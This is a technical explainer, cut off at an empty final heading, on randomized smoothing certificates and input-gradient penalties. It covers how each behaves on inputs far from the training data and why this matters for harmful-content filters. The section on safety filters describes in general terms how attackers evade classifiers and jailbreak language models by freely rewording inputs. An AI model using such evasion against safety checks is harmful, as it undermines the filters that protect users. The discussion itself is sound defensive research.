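# Randomized smoothing and gradient regularisation far from the training data: adversarial robustness and harmful-content filters

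## Adversarial inputs and what it means to be far from the training data

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed list of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "harmful" or "harmless" for a message. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to assign labels from labelled examples called the training data. In many of them, a change to a photograph too small for a person to see can flip the label, and an attacker can search for such changes. Randomized smoothing and gradient regularisation are two defences against this. Randomized smoothing runs the original model, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. It also yields a certificate, which is a proof that the label stays the same for every input within a stated distance. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty during training on how fast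 the model's output or its error changes as the input changes.

Researchers usually test randomized smoothing and gradient regularisation on inputs that resemble the training data. An attacker can submit other inputs, and how much protection remains then depends on the input and on what we want the classifier to do with it.

### From input to label

Take a toy classifier for images of four grey pixels, x₁ to x₄, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It computes a score, or logit, for each label. Let the score for "dog" always be 0, and let the score for "cat" be

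z = 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2x₄.

A function called softmax turns the scores into confidences. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the confidences are positive and add up to one. The label is the class with the highest confidence. For the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), the cat score is 0.8. The confidence in "cat" is e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + 1), or 69%, so the label is "cat".

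Darkening the first and third pixels by 0.15 and brightening the other two by the same amount lowers the cat score to −0.4 and the confidence in "cat" to 40%, so the label becomes "dog". If the picture still shows a cat, the altered image is an adversarial example.

The change has to be visible with four pixels but not with many, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed with a short calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, then moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves any further. If the toy classifier had 10,000 pixels with weights of the same size, a change of 0.00006 per pixel would shift the score as much as 0.15 did before. Their own linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with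 an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they moved each pixel by up to 0.25 against the weights. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same mechanism to work on them.

Some definitions of "adversarial example" are broader than others. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define it narrowly as an input that lies within a small distance ε of an ordinary input but receives a different label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, include any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err, so their definition, unlike the narrow one, covers inputs composed from scratch. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, also prefers the broad definition and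 adds that the attacker need not succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

### Distance and rate of change

Two measures of distance recur in this literature. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single input number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on the toy image has size 0.15 in ℓ∞ and 0.30 in ℓ2. Both norms only roughly match how large a change looks to people. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable but is usually a large change in any norm of this family.

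The input gradient lists how fast an output changes as each input number changes. It points in the direction of fastest increase, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. For the toy cat score, the gradient is (2, −2, 2, −2) at every image, with ℓ2 length 4. In a neural network, the gradient varies between inputs, so the output can still change quickly a short distance from an input where the gradient is small.

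A Lipschitz constant of a function f is an upper bound on its rate of change that holds everywhere. It is a number L such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′. The toy cat score has the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant 4, so an image with a score of 0.8 must change by at least 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 before its score can reach zero and its label can change.

Projected gradient descent is the standard attack within a fixed distance of the original input. It repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss (the number that measures the model's error), and after each step it pulls the result back inside the allowed distance. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use a form of adversarial training that runs this attack during training and fits the model to the attacked examples. Their model for CIFAR-10, a collection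 of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. Progress since then has been slow, and in *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small, bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

### Four situations under one name

An off-distribution input is unlike the inputs in the training data. The term covers at least four situations, which call for different behaviour from the classifier.

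One is a small step off the data manifold. Almost no combination of pixel values looks like a photograph, and many researchers assume that natural images lie near a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) splits a small change to an image into a part along this surface and a part at right angles to it, the off-manifold perturbation. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) reports that ordinary attacks consist almost entirely of off-manifold perturbation. Stutz and colleagues built a set of letter images whose manifold they knew exactly, attacked a classifier, and looked for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image. They also found adversarial examples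 on or near the manifold, such as a handwritten 8 that has lost its tail, but these were much harder to produce.

Statistics alone does not determine the right label off the manifold, even when the step is small and a person still sees the same letter. Srinivas and colleagues note that even the ideal classifier, computed from perfect knowledge of how each class generates its data, is undefined off the manifold, because no class has any probability there. The manifold is itself an assumption, and it is doubtful for text. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the lists of numbers that four open language models use to represent words and word fragments. In all four models, they found tokens around which the data were inconsistent with a smooth, gently curved surface.

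Inputs can also differ from the training data because of natural corruption or a change of domain. A photograph may be blurred, a scan may come from a different hospital, or a classifier trained on photographs of dogs may receive drawings of them. The correct label stays the same, and the classifier should still find it. This is usually called covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists adversarial examples and changes of domain together under that term, since both alter the inputs but leave the set of labels unchanged. This grouping is too coarse for security, because an attacker searches for the classifier's weaknesses, while blur and fog occur independently of them.

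An input may also have nothing to do with the task. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier that receives selfies. None of its labels is right, so they conclude that the model should make no prediction. Softmax cannot abstain in this way, because it divides a total confidence of one among the known labels. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the underlying premise the closed set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs implicitly treats every input as one or the other.

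Finally, an attacker may choose the input freely. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they are allowed to do:

- make a change that no human could notice to an input they did not pick;
- make any change to such an input that preserves its content, so that a picture of a particular person still shows that person;
- submit anything that would look like a real input to a human;
- submit anything that carries a required content, such as an advertisement or working malicious code;
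- submit anything at all.

From the third item on, the attacker need not start from a given input, so there may be no original to measure distance from. The input may be close to the training data or far from it. This situation is different because the attacker searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong. Good average performance on a test set, however varied, is therefore weak evidence about how the classifier will handle that input.

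### Stable, correct and unsure

Discussions of robustness often conflate three properties. A label is stable if it stays the same when the input changes slightly. It is correct if it matches what the input is. A classifier has appropriate uncertainty if its confidence is low on inputs that its training gave it no basis for classifying.

The toy classifier can be more stable and more confident on a meaningless pattern than on the genuine cat. Suppose the image (1, 0, 1, 0), which alternates pure white and pure black, resembles no cat or dog in the training data. Its cat score is 4, and the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 98%. The nearest image with a different label is at an ℓ2 distance of 4 / 4 = 1, five times as far as for the genuine cat.

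A constant classifier is the extreme case. Suppose a model labels every image "cat". Its gradient and Lipschitz constant are both zero, and no attack of any size changes its label. On a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs, it is right only half the time. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case for randomized smoothing, in which a model that favours the same class by the same margin at every point is certified everywhere, but the certificates are useless. A content filter that passes every message is just as stable, and if one message in a hundred is harmful, it is 99% accurate even though it misses every harmful message. A filter that blocks everything is also constant, and Rando and colleagues similarly remark that a language model that refuses all requests is safe but useless.

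The gap seen in a constant classifier also exists locally in any model. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the present label is right. An adversarial example that sits well inside the wrong region can therefore receive a certificate too. This does little harm in published experiments, because the researchers know the true labels and can discount certificates for wrong predictions. The operator of a deployed system doesn't have the true labels, so they can't do the same.

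A model's confidence is a poor substitute for the missing labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested fourteen image classifiers with a confidence threshold that let through 95% of ordinary images. On average, it also let through more than 60% of off-distribution images. For a language model that classifies how two sentences relate, the figure was above 90% on sentence pairs from two other datasets. Their explanation is that such scores measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, which can be low even for an input the model was never meant to label. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs will give a confident answer for an aeroplane that shares the features separating the two. Natural corruption causes a milder problem. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which the gap between confidence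 and accuracy widened as the test images became more corrupted.

A model's output should stay stable when its input moves, but its confidence should decline as the input moves away from the training data. These aims are in some tension, though they are compatible if the decline is gradual. A bound on the output's rate of change permits a gradual decline but does not produce one.

### Why safety filters make the question practical

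A safety filter is a classifier that decides whether a text or an image is harmful and should be blocked. Its adversaries seldom limit themselves to the slight changes assumed in the small-perturbation literature. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make an indistinguishable change to a given input, and could not find a compelling example. The cases they did find were closer to content filtering. Spammers create images from scratch to evade detection. People who want objectionable material on a social network will accept large, obvious alterations as long as the material remains recognisable, and viewers of a pirated boxing match tolerate odd cropping.

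In image classification, limiting how far an attacker's image can be from the original makes sense, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack. Rando and colleagues explain why this reasoning fails for jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. The model should not produce harmful output for any input, so there is no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always place no limit on the attacker's choice of input.

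An adversary trying to get past a filter has one real constraint, which is that the input must still have its harmful effect on a human reader or on the model behind the filter. This constrains the input's meaning, so a complete rewording can satisfy it while being far from every message in the filter's training data, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance.

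## What a randomized smoothing certificate guarantees at any input

A randomized smoothing certificate is valid at every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. But it covers only a short distance from the input, and that distance depends on how the base classifier labels heavily distorted copies of the input.

### The algorithm

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It uses Gaussian noise, so every number in the input receives an independent random shift from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier's label for an input x is the label that the base classifier is most likely to give to x plus noise. For a neural network, nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so the algorithm estimates them by sampling:

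1. Make a small number of noisy copies of the input (100 in the original experiments), run the base classifier on each, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Make a much larger number of new noisy copies (100,000) and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA, the true probability that a noisy copy receives the candidate label. The bound is too high with probability at most α (0.001).
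4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the label together with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(bound).

The second batch is separate from the first because the winner of a small vote often wins partly by chance, and counting the same votes again would overstate its support. In step 4, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

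The theorem behind step 4 is slightly more general. Let pA be the probability of the most likely label and pB that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every input within the ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The algorithm conservatively treats every copy without the leading label as having the runner-up's label. Then pB = 1 − pA, and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

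With σ = 0.5 and two labels, a pA of 0.99 gives a radius of about 1.16, and a pA of 0.6 gives about 0.13. Estimating pA from samples makes the certified radius smaller, because the algorithm uses a lower bound on pA. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the label "cat", the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.15. If 60 of 100 copies do, the lower bound is below one half, and the algorithm abstains.

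An operator who wants a label without a radius needs far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and each prediction took 0.15 seconds. The classifier abstained on 12% of the test images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also exploit abstention inside the certified radius by looking for a change slightly shorter than R that splits the votes almost evenly. The smoothed classifier's true label remains the same, but the sampling procedure will often abstain.

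### Why the radius is correct, and why it cannot be larger

The formula can be derived for two labels by finding the worst base classifier compatible with the vote. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the base classifier labels a share pA of that cloud "cat". An attacker who adds δ to x shifts the cloud by δ. The "cat" share falls the most if the "cat" points are those with the lowest ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original cloud's density. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst case is therefore a linear classifier with a boundary at right angles to δ, which labels points behind the boundary "cat" and points beyond it in the direction of δ "dog". This step is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two probability distributions apart.

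For the "cat" side to contain a share pA of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The attacker's change brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, and the share of "cat" becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The share of "cat" stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share to 91%, and one of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%. The share cannot fall further for any other base classifier with the same pA, so the guarantee holds for all of them.

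The radius R is also tight, because the worst-case linear classifier is itself a possible base classifier. For any change longer than R, some base classifier gives the same vote shares at x but a different smoothed label at the changed input. A method that uses only the vote shares and the noise level therefore cannot certify a larger radius. Two earlier guarantees for the same procedure certified smaller radii. Lecuyer and colleagues derived theirs from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without revealing individual records, and used it to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. Bai Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger radius than Lecuyer's.

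A certificate that is tight in this sense can still understate how robust a particular network is. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same label everywhere, even though the certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero. The base classifier assigns the minority label in a band around that point, wide enough for the label to get almost half the votes there and fewer anywhere else. A small radius may therefore mean that an adversarial example is close, or only that the vote shares are not enough to rule one out.

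### A guarantee that does not depend on the data

The base classifier in the theorem can be any function from inputs to labels. The theorem also assumes nothing about the data, including the training set and the data manifold, so the certificate is as valid for a meaningless pattern as for a photograph.

For example, the cat score of the four-pixel toy classifier from the previous section has a gradient of length 4, so noise with σ = 0.5 shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation 2. The cat image has a score of 0.8, which gives pA = Φ(0.4), or 66%, and a certified radius of 0.2. The meaningless pattern of alternating white and black pixels has a score of 4, which gives pA = Φ(2), or 98%, and a certified radius of 1. Both radii equal the true distance to the nearest image with a different label, as Cohen and colleagues prove for all linear classifiers with two labels.

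Each certificate applies to a single input. Published results give the share of test images certified to at least a given radius, which predicts little about an input from a different distribution. The smoothed classifier may abstain on such an input or certify only a tiny radius, and the operator can find out only by running the certification algorithm on that input.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof that turns the theorem into a statement about the whole input space. Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x receives some fixed label. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has the Lipschitz constant 1/σ:

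|Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x′))| ≤ ‖x − x′‖/σ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the leading label's value of Φ⁻¹ falls by at most r/σ, and the runner-up's rises by at most r/σ. The two cannot meet until 2r/σ equals the gap between them, which gives the formula for the certified radius R. The conversion to standard deviations matters because the probability p changes more slowly as it approaches 0 or 1, and a single bound on its slope does not account for this. Salman and colleagues also derive a Lipschitz constant for p itself, but at σ = 1 it certifies a radius of only 0.63, even when pA is 1.

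The proof through the Lipschitz constant also allows different noise levels for different inputs. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, show that the certificate remains valid if the noise level σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They use one smoothed classifier to set σ and a second to predict the label, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. This adds about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, the method raised certified accuracy at radii between 0.5 and 1.0 by a relative 16% to 20% over earlier methods that adapt the noise. At an unfamiliar input, the first classifier may set a poor noise level, which can shrink the radius but does not invalidate the certificate.

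### How far the certificate reaches

The number of samples caps the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower confidence bound on pA is only α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With an error rate of α = 0.001, the caps are as follows.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Largest certified radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
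| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

A constant classifier never changes its label, but with 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, its certified radius cannot exceed 1.91. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues also show this cap. At σ = 0.5, they certified 29% of the test images at a radius of 1.5 and none at 2.0.

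*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% rules out security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more samples. But if all the votes agree, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. If the number of samples stays at 100,000, the largest radius that can be certified falls only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The operator still has to allow for repeated attempts, because an attacker who resubmits an input gets a new draw of the noise each time.

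These radii are small compared with the distances between unrelated images. CIFAR-10 photographs have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Choosing each number uniformly at random produces an image of static. Each number's mean squared distance from 0.5 is 1/12, so the static lies about √(3,072/12) = 16 units from a plain mid-grey image. At σ = 0.5, the Lipschitz bound allows a label's probability to fall from 99.99% to 0.01% over a distance of 3.7, so the mid-grey image and the static can have different labels, each with an almost unanimous vote. Smoothing prevents abrupt changes between them, but it doesn't control which label a distant region receives or how large the majority is.

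### Every vote comes from an unnatural image

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image a long way, because the squared shifts of all 3,072 values add up. The typical distance is σ√3,072, or about 28, and almost every noisy copy lies between 26.6 and 28.8 units from the original. A mid-grey image is closer than that to an image of static. The noise also pushes about a third of a mid-grey image's values outside the valid range. Smoothing therefore evaluates the base classifier far from the data manifold even when the input is an ordinary photograph.

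Noise of length 28 gives a certified radius of just about 1 because the proof depends only on the component of the noise along the direction of the attacker's perturbation. That component has a standard deviation of 0.5 regardless of the number of dimensions.

If a base classifier is trained only on clean photographs, its training data contains nothing like these noisy copies. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, standard smoothing classified 0.4% of the test images correctly when the base classifier had been trained without noise, and 56.5% when it had been trained with noise. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 8.4%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, and 63.4%. The theorem held in all four cases, but a valid certificate is of little use if the base classifier cannot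 classify the copies correctly. Cohen and colleagues found that the noise level in training should match the one used for certification, and that too little noise in training seems to do more damage than too much.

Training with noise prepares the base classifier for noisy versions of the training photographs, but not for noisy versions of an off-distribution input. There is therefore no general reason to expect the classifier to assign a large majority of those noisy versions to the same class, or to expect the majority class to be sensible.

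A newer approach leaves the classifier's training largely unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. But denoising introduces its own distribution shift, as Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed it again, and compared the results with the originals. The denoiser estimated part of the noise incorrectly, so the classifier received images unlike the ones it had learned from, and the difference grew with σ. To correct for this, they search for noise that leads to especially misleading denoised images and continue training the classifier on those images.

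### Certified accuracy and its cost since 2019

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table gives results for ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| ImageNet classifier | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
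| Diffusion denoiser and unmodified classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Diffusion denoiser and training on misleading noise, 2025 (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The two middle rows show earlier denoising methods, using figures reported by Hedayatnia and colleagues. Between the first row's method and the others, Salman and colleagues trained the base classifier on attacks against its smoothed version and reached 56% at a radius of 0.5. The 2025 results come from 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four to five points. Their lead over the best earlier denoising method could be due to chance at most radii, but the improvement since 2019 is far too large for that. Part of that improvement comes from larger models. The 2019 base classifier was a ResNet-50, a mid-sized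 image network, while the 2025 system combines a classifier with 87 million parameters and a denoiser with 552 million.

Certification has not become correspondingly faster. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds in 2026 with a newer network on a data-centre processor. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 691 seconds even with a compact network.

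Some ways of reducing computation preserve the guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) lists methods that use fewer samples on easy inputs or reuse samples across related classifiers. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a more efficient statistical procedure for bounding pA cut the time per ImageNet image to 24.9 seconds with almost no change in certified accuracy.

Larger reductions in computation tend to weaken the guarantee. Lin and colleagues propose running the network once and approximating how noise would spread its outputs. This takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, and they report a certified accuracy of 58.2% at a radius of 0.5 without training the network on noisy images. Their confidence bound accounts for random sampling from the approximation but not for the approximation's error. That error can be very large because the calculation assumes the noise is small, whereas at σ = 0.5 its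 typical length in a 224 by 224 colour image is about 194. At the same noise level, they measured an accuracy of 0.4% for standard smoothing, also without noise training. If both results come from the same network, as the description of the experiments indicates, the reported radii cannot belong to the smoothed classifier that the theorem describes.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explicitly trades the guarantee at each input for less computation. It proposes "proxy" certificates with a marginal guarantee, which limits the error rate on average over inputs. That average depends on which inputs are included, so the proxy certificates lose the property that makes the original certificate valid for off-distribution inputs.

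### What high dimension does to the radius

The formula for R does not contain the number of dimensions, but the protection per pixel depends on that number. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 covers a change of the full 255 grey levels to one pixel value, 25 levels to 100 values, or 8 levels to 1,000 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, each can move by only two thirds of a level. A shift of 8 levels in every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on a 224-by-224 image, and 12.2 is far larger than any radius in the table above.

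Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise. A classifier for large images that does this first can therefore use twice the noise level with the same accuracy, which doubles the certified radius. The argument is correct for a classifier that ignores fine detail, but quadrupling the number of pixels also doubles the ℓ2 length of a fixed change to every pixel, so the certified change per pixel stays the same.

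Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, study a different effect of dimension. They examine how much of the region where the base classifier gives a certain label keeps that label after smoothing. If the region is a ball, its centre keeps the label only while enough of the noisy copies stay inside. The typical length of the noise is σ√d in d dimensions, so with two labels the region disappears once σ√d is about as large as the ball's radius. For a ball of radius 1, they calculate that this happens at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and 0.141 in fifty.

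More generally, they prove that every bounded region shrinks if the noise is strong enough. Unbounded regions can also shrink, and with two labels this happens to any region that fits inside a half-space without filling it. A half-space keeps its shape, so smoothing leaves linear classifiers unchanged. The labels around a bounded region gain the space it loses, so smoothing favours some labels over others.

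The same imbalance appears in real classifiers. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise and smoothed them at the same noise level. The table also gives the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over the test set, counting wrong predictions as zero.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Mean radius, correct predictions only | ACR |
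|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

As noise increases, the certificates of the images that the classifier still gets right keep growing, but there are fewer such images, so the ACR peaks at a moderate noise level. Accuracy also falls more for some classes than for others. At σ = 1.00, the classifier recognised about 22% of cats but 68% of ships. Training with noise reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. Without such training, accuracy is already 0% on the worst class and 100% on the best at σ = 0.12. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image instead of one helped somewhat, but with 50 copies, accuracy on the worst class at σ = 0.50 fell to zero.

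The shrinking result also constrains how the base classifier behaves far from the data. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all valid images lie in a ball of radius √d/2 around mid-grey. Mohapatra and colleagues show that a label whose region stays within this ball cannot receive any certificate once σ exceeds about 0.71, whatever the dimension. Cohen and colleagues obtained certificates at σ = 1.00, so their base classifier must have assigned ordinary labels to large areas outside the ball, where no valid image exists. Certification with strong noise therefore depends on the base classifier labelling such inputs consistently, although a classifier with appropriate uncertainty should have low confidence in any label there.

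## What a penalty on input gradients constrains

Gradient regularisation acts only during training. The trained network labels an input in a single pass, without noisy copies, and its output comes with no robustness certificate. Training computes the penalty only at the training inputs, so any effect on other inputs is indirect.

### The objective

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its average loss over the training data. Gradient regularisation adds a second term and minimises the average of

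ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here ℓ(x) is the loss on a training input x with its correct label, ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For most classifiers the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

The input-gradient penalty goes back to *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992). Drucker and Le Cun wanted better accuracy on unseen data and reasoned that small changes to an input should not change the output. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, works backwards from the loss. Double backpropagation uses one pass to find ∇ℓ(x) and another to find how the penalty changes with the parameters.

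In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested the penalty as a defence on small images of digits and letters. Penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, and when the changes to the images were large, they generally did better than adversarially trained networks. Penalised networks seemed vulnerable to examples made specifically for them, but some of their answers to those examples were arguably not errors, because the altered digit had come to look like the attacker's target.

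Double backpropagation is slow on large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced it with a finite difference. They compute the direction d of the gradient, take a short step of length h along it, and measure how much the loss changes:

‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)².

The method treats d as fixed, so it needs only two ordinary passes. On CIFAR-10 it was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. A penalised ImageNet network took about 33 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an undefended one.

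### Small noise and one-step attacks

Training on slightly noisy inputs has nearly the same effect as the penalty, as Bishop (1995) proved in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Take a network with one output f(x), a target t and the loss ½(f − t)². Add independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² to every input number. If the noise is small, a second-order expansion of f gives the average loss

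½(f − t)² + ½σ²‖∇f‖² + ½σ²(f − t)D,

where D is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each input number. At the optimum, f is close to the average target, so the last term averages out. What remains is a penalty of strength σ²/2 on the gradient of the output.

For cross-entropy with two labels, the corresponding term is ½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇z‖², where z is the score and p is the confidence. If the confidences match the true label frequencies, this term equals σ²/2 times the average of ‖∇ℓ‖², so small noise corresponds to the penalty with λ = σ²/2.

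Finlay and Oberman therefore expected penalised networks to be about as robust as networks trained for randomized smoothing. But smoothing uses strong noise, which puts the noisy copies of an input far outside the range where a second-order expansion is reliable. Training on these copies fits the network to labels at distant points, which the penalty does not do.

The penalty also approximates adversarial training with a single attack step. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, expand the loss after a step of size ε in the worst direction d:

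ℓ(x + εd) = ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + terms of order ε².

Training on such examples adds roughly ε times the gradient norm, not its square, to the loss. This is the ℓ2 norm when the attack's changes are limited in ℓ2, and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) when they are limited in ℓ∞. In the four-pixel toy classifier, the gradient of the cat score has ℓ1 norm 8, so moving every pixel by 0.15 lowered the score by 8 × 0.15 = 1.2.

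The squared penalty arises if the attacker may take a step of any length r and maximises the increase in loss minus r²/(2δ). To first order, this objective is r‖∇ℓ‖ − r²/(2δ). Its maximum is (δ/2)‖∇ℓ‖², at r = δ‖∇ℓ‖.

### A local bound and its missing ingredient

How far does a small gradient protect an input? Suppose an attacker moves x in a straight line. The slope of the loss along that line starts at no more than ‖∇ℓ(x)‖. If the slope grows by at most C per unit of distance, it is at most ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + Ct after a distance t. Integrating the slope over a step v of length ε gives

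ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + ½Cε².

Let ℓ₀ be the lowest loss at which the network can misclassify an input. The label cannot change as long as the right-hand side stays below ℓ₀. This requires a large gap between ℓ(x) and ℓ₀, a small gradient and a small curvature C.

Curvature can outweigh both the gap and the gradient. For a gap of 1 and a gradient of length 0.1, the bound guarantees the label up to a distance of 10 if there is no curvature. With C = 2 the distance falls to 0.95, and with C = 200 it falls to just under 0.1. At C = 200, reducing the gradient to zero would barely increase the distance.

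Many networks do not have a finite C. Networks apply a nonlinear function, called an activation function, to their intermediate values. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is therefore made of linear pieces, and its slope jumps where two pieces meet. Finlay and Oberman cover this case by replacing ½Cε² with ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation, over all inputs and all steps of length at most ε.

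A certificate would need a proven upper limit on C or ω(ε), and the gradient at x does not provide either limit. Finlay and Oberman estimated ω(ε) from samples of the data, and the estimates were sometimes too low. For one penalised CIFAR-10 network, their bound implied an error rate of at most 19.4% when each pixel value could change by 2/255, but attacks raised it to 24.9%.

Estimates from data are even less reliable for off-distribution inputs. Finlay, Calder and colleagues point out that the largest gradient over the training data can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the gradient throughout the input space.

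### A perfect score on the data and a reversed extrapolation

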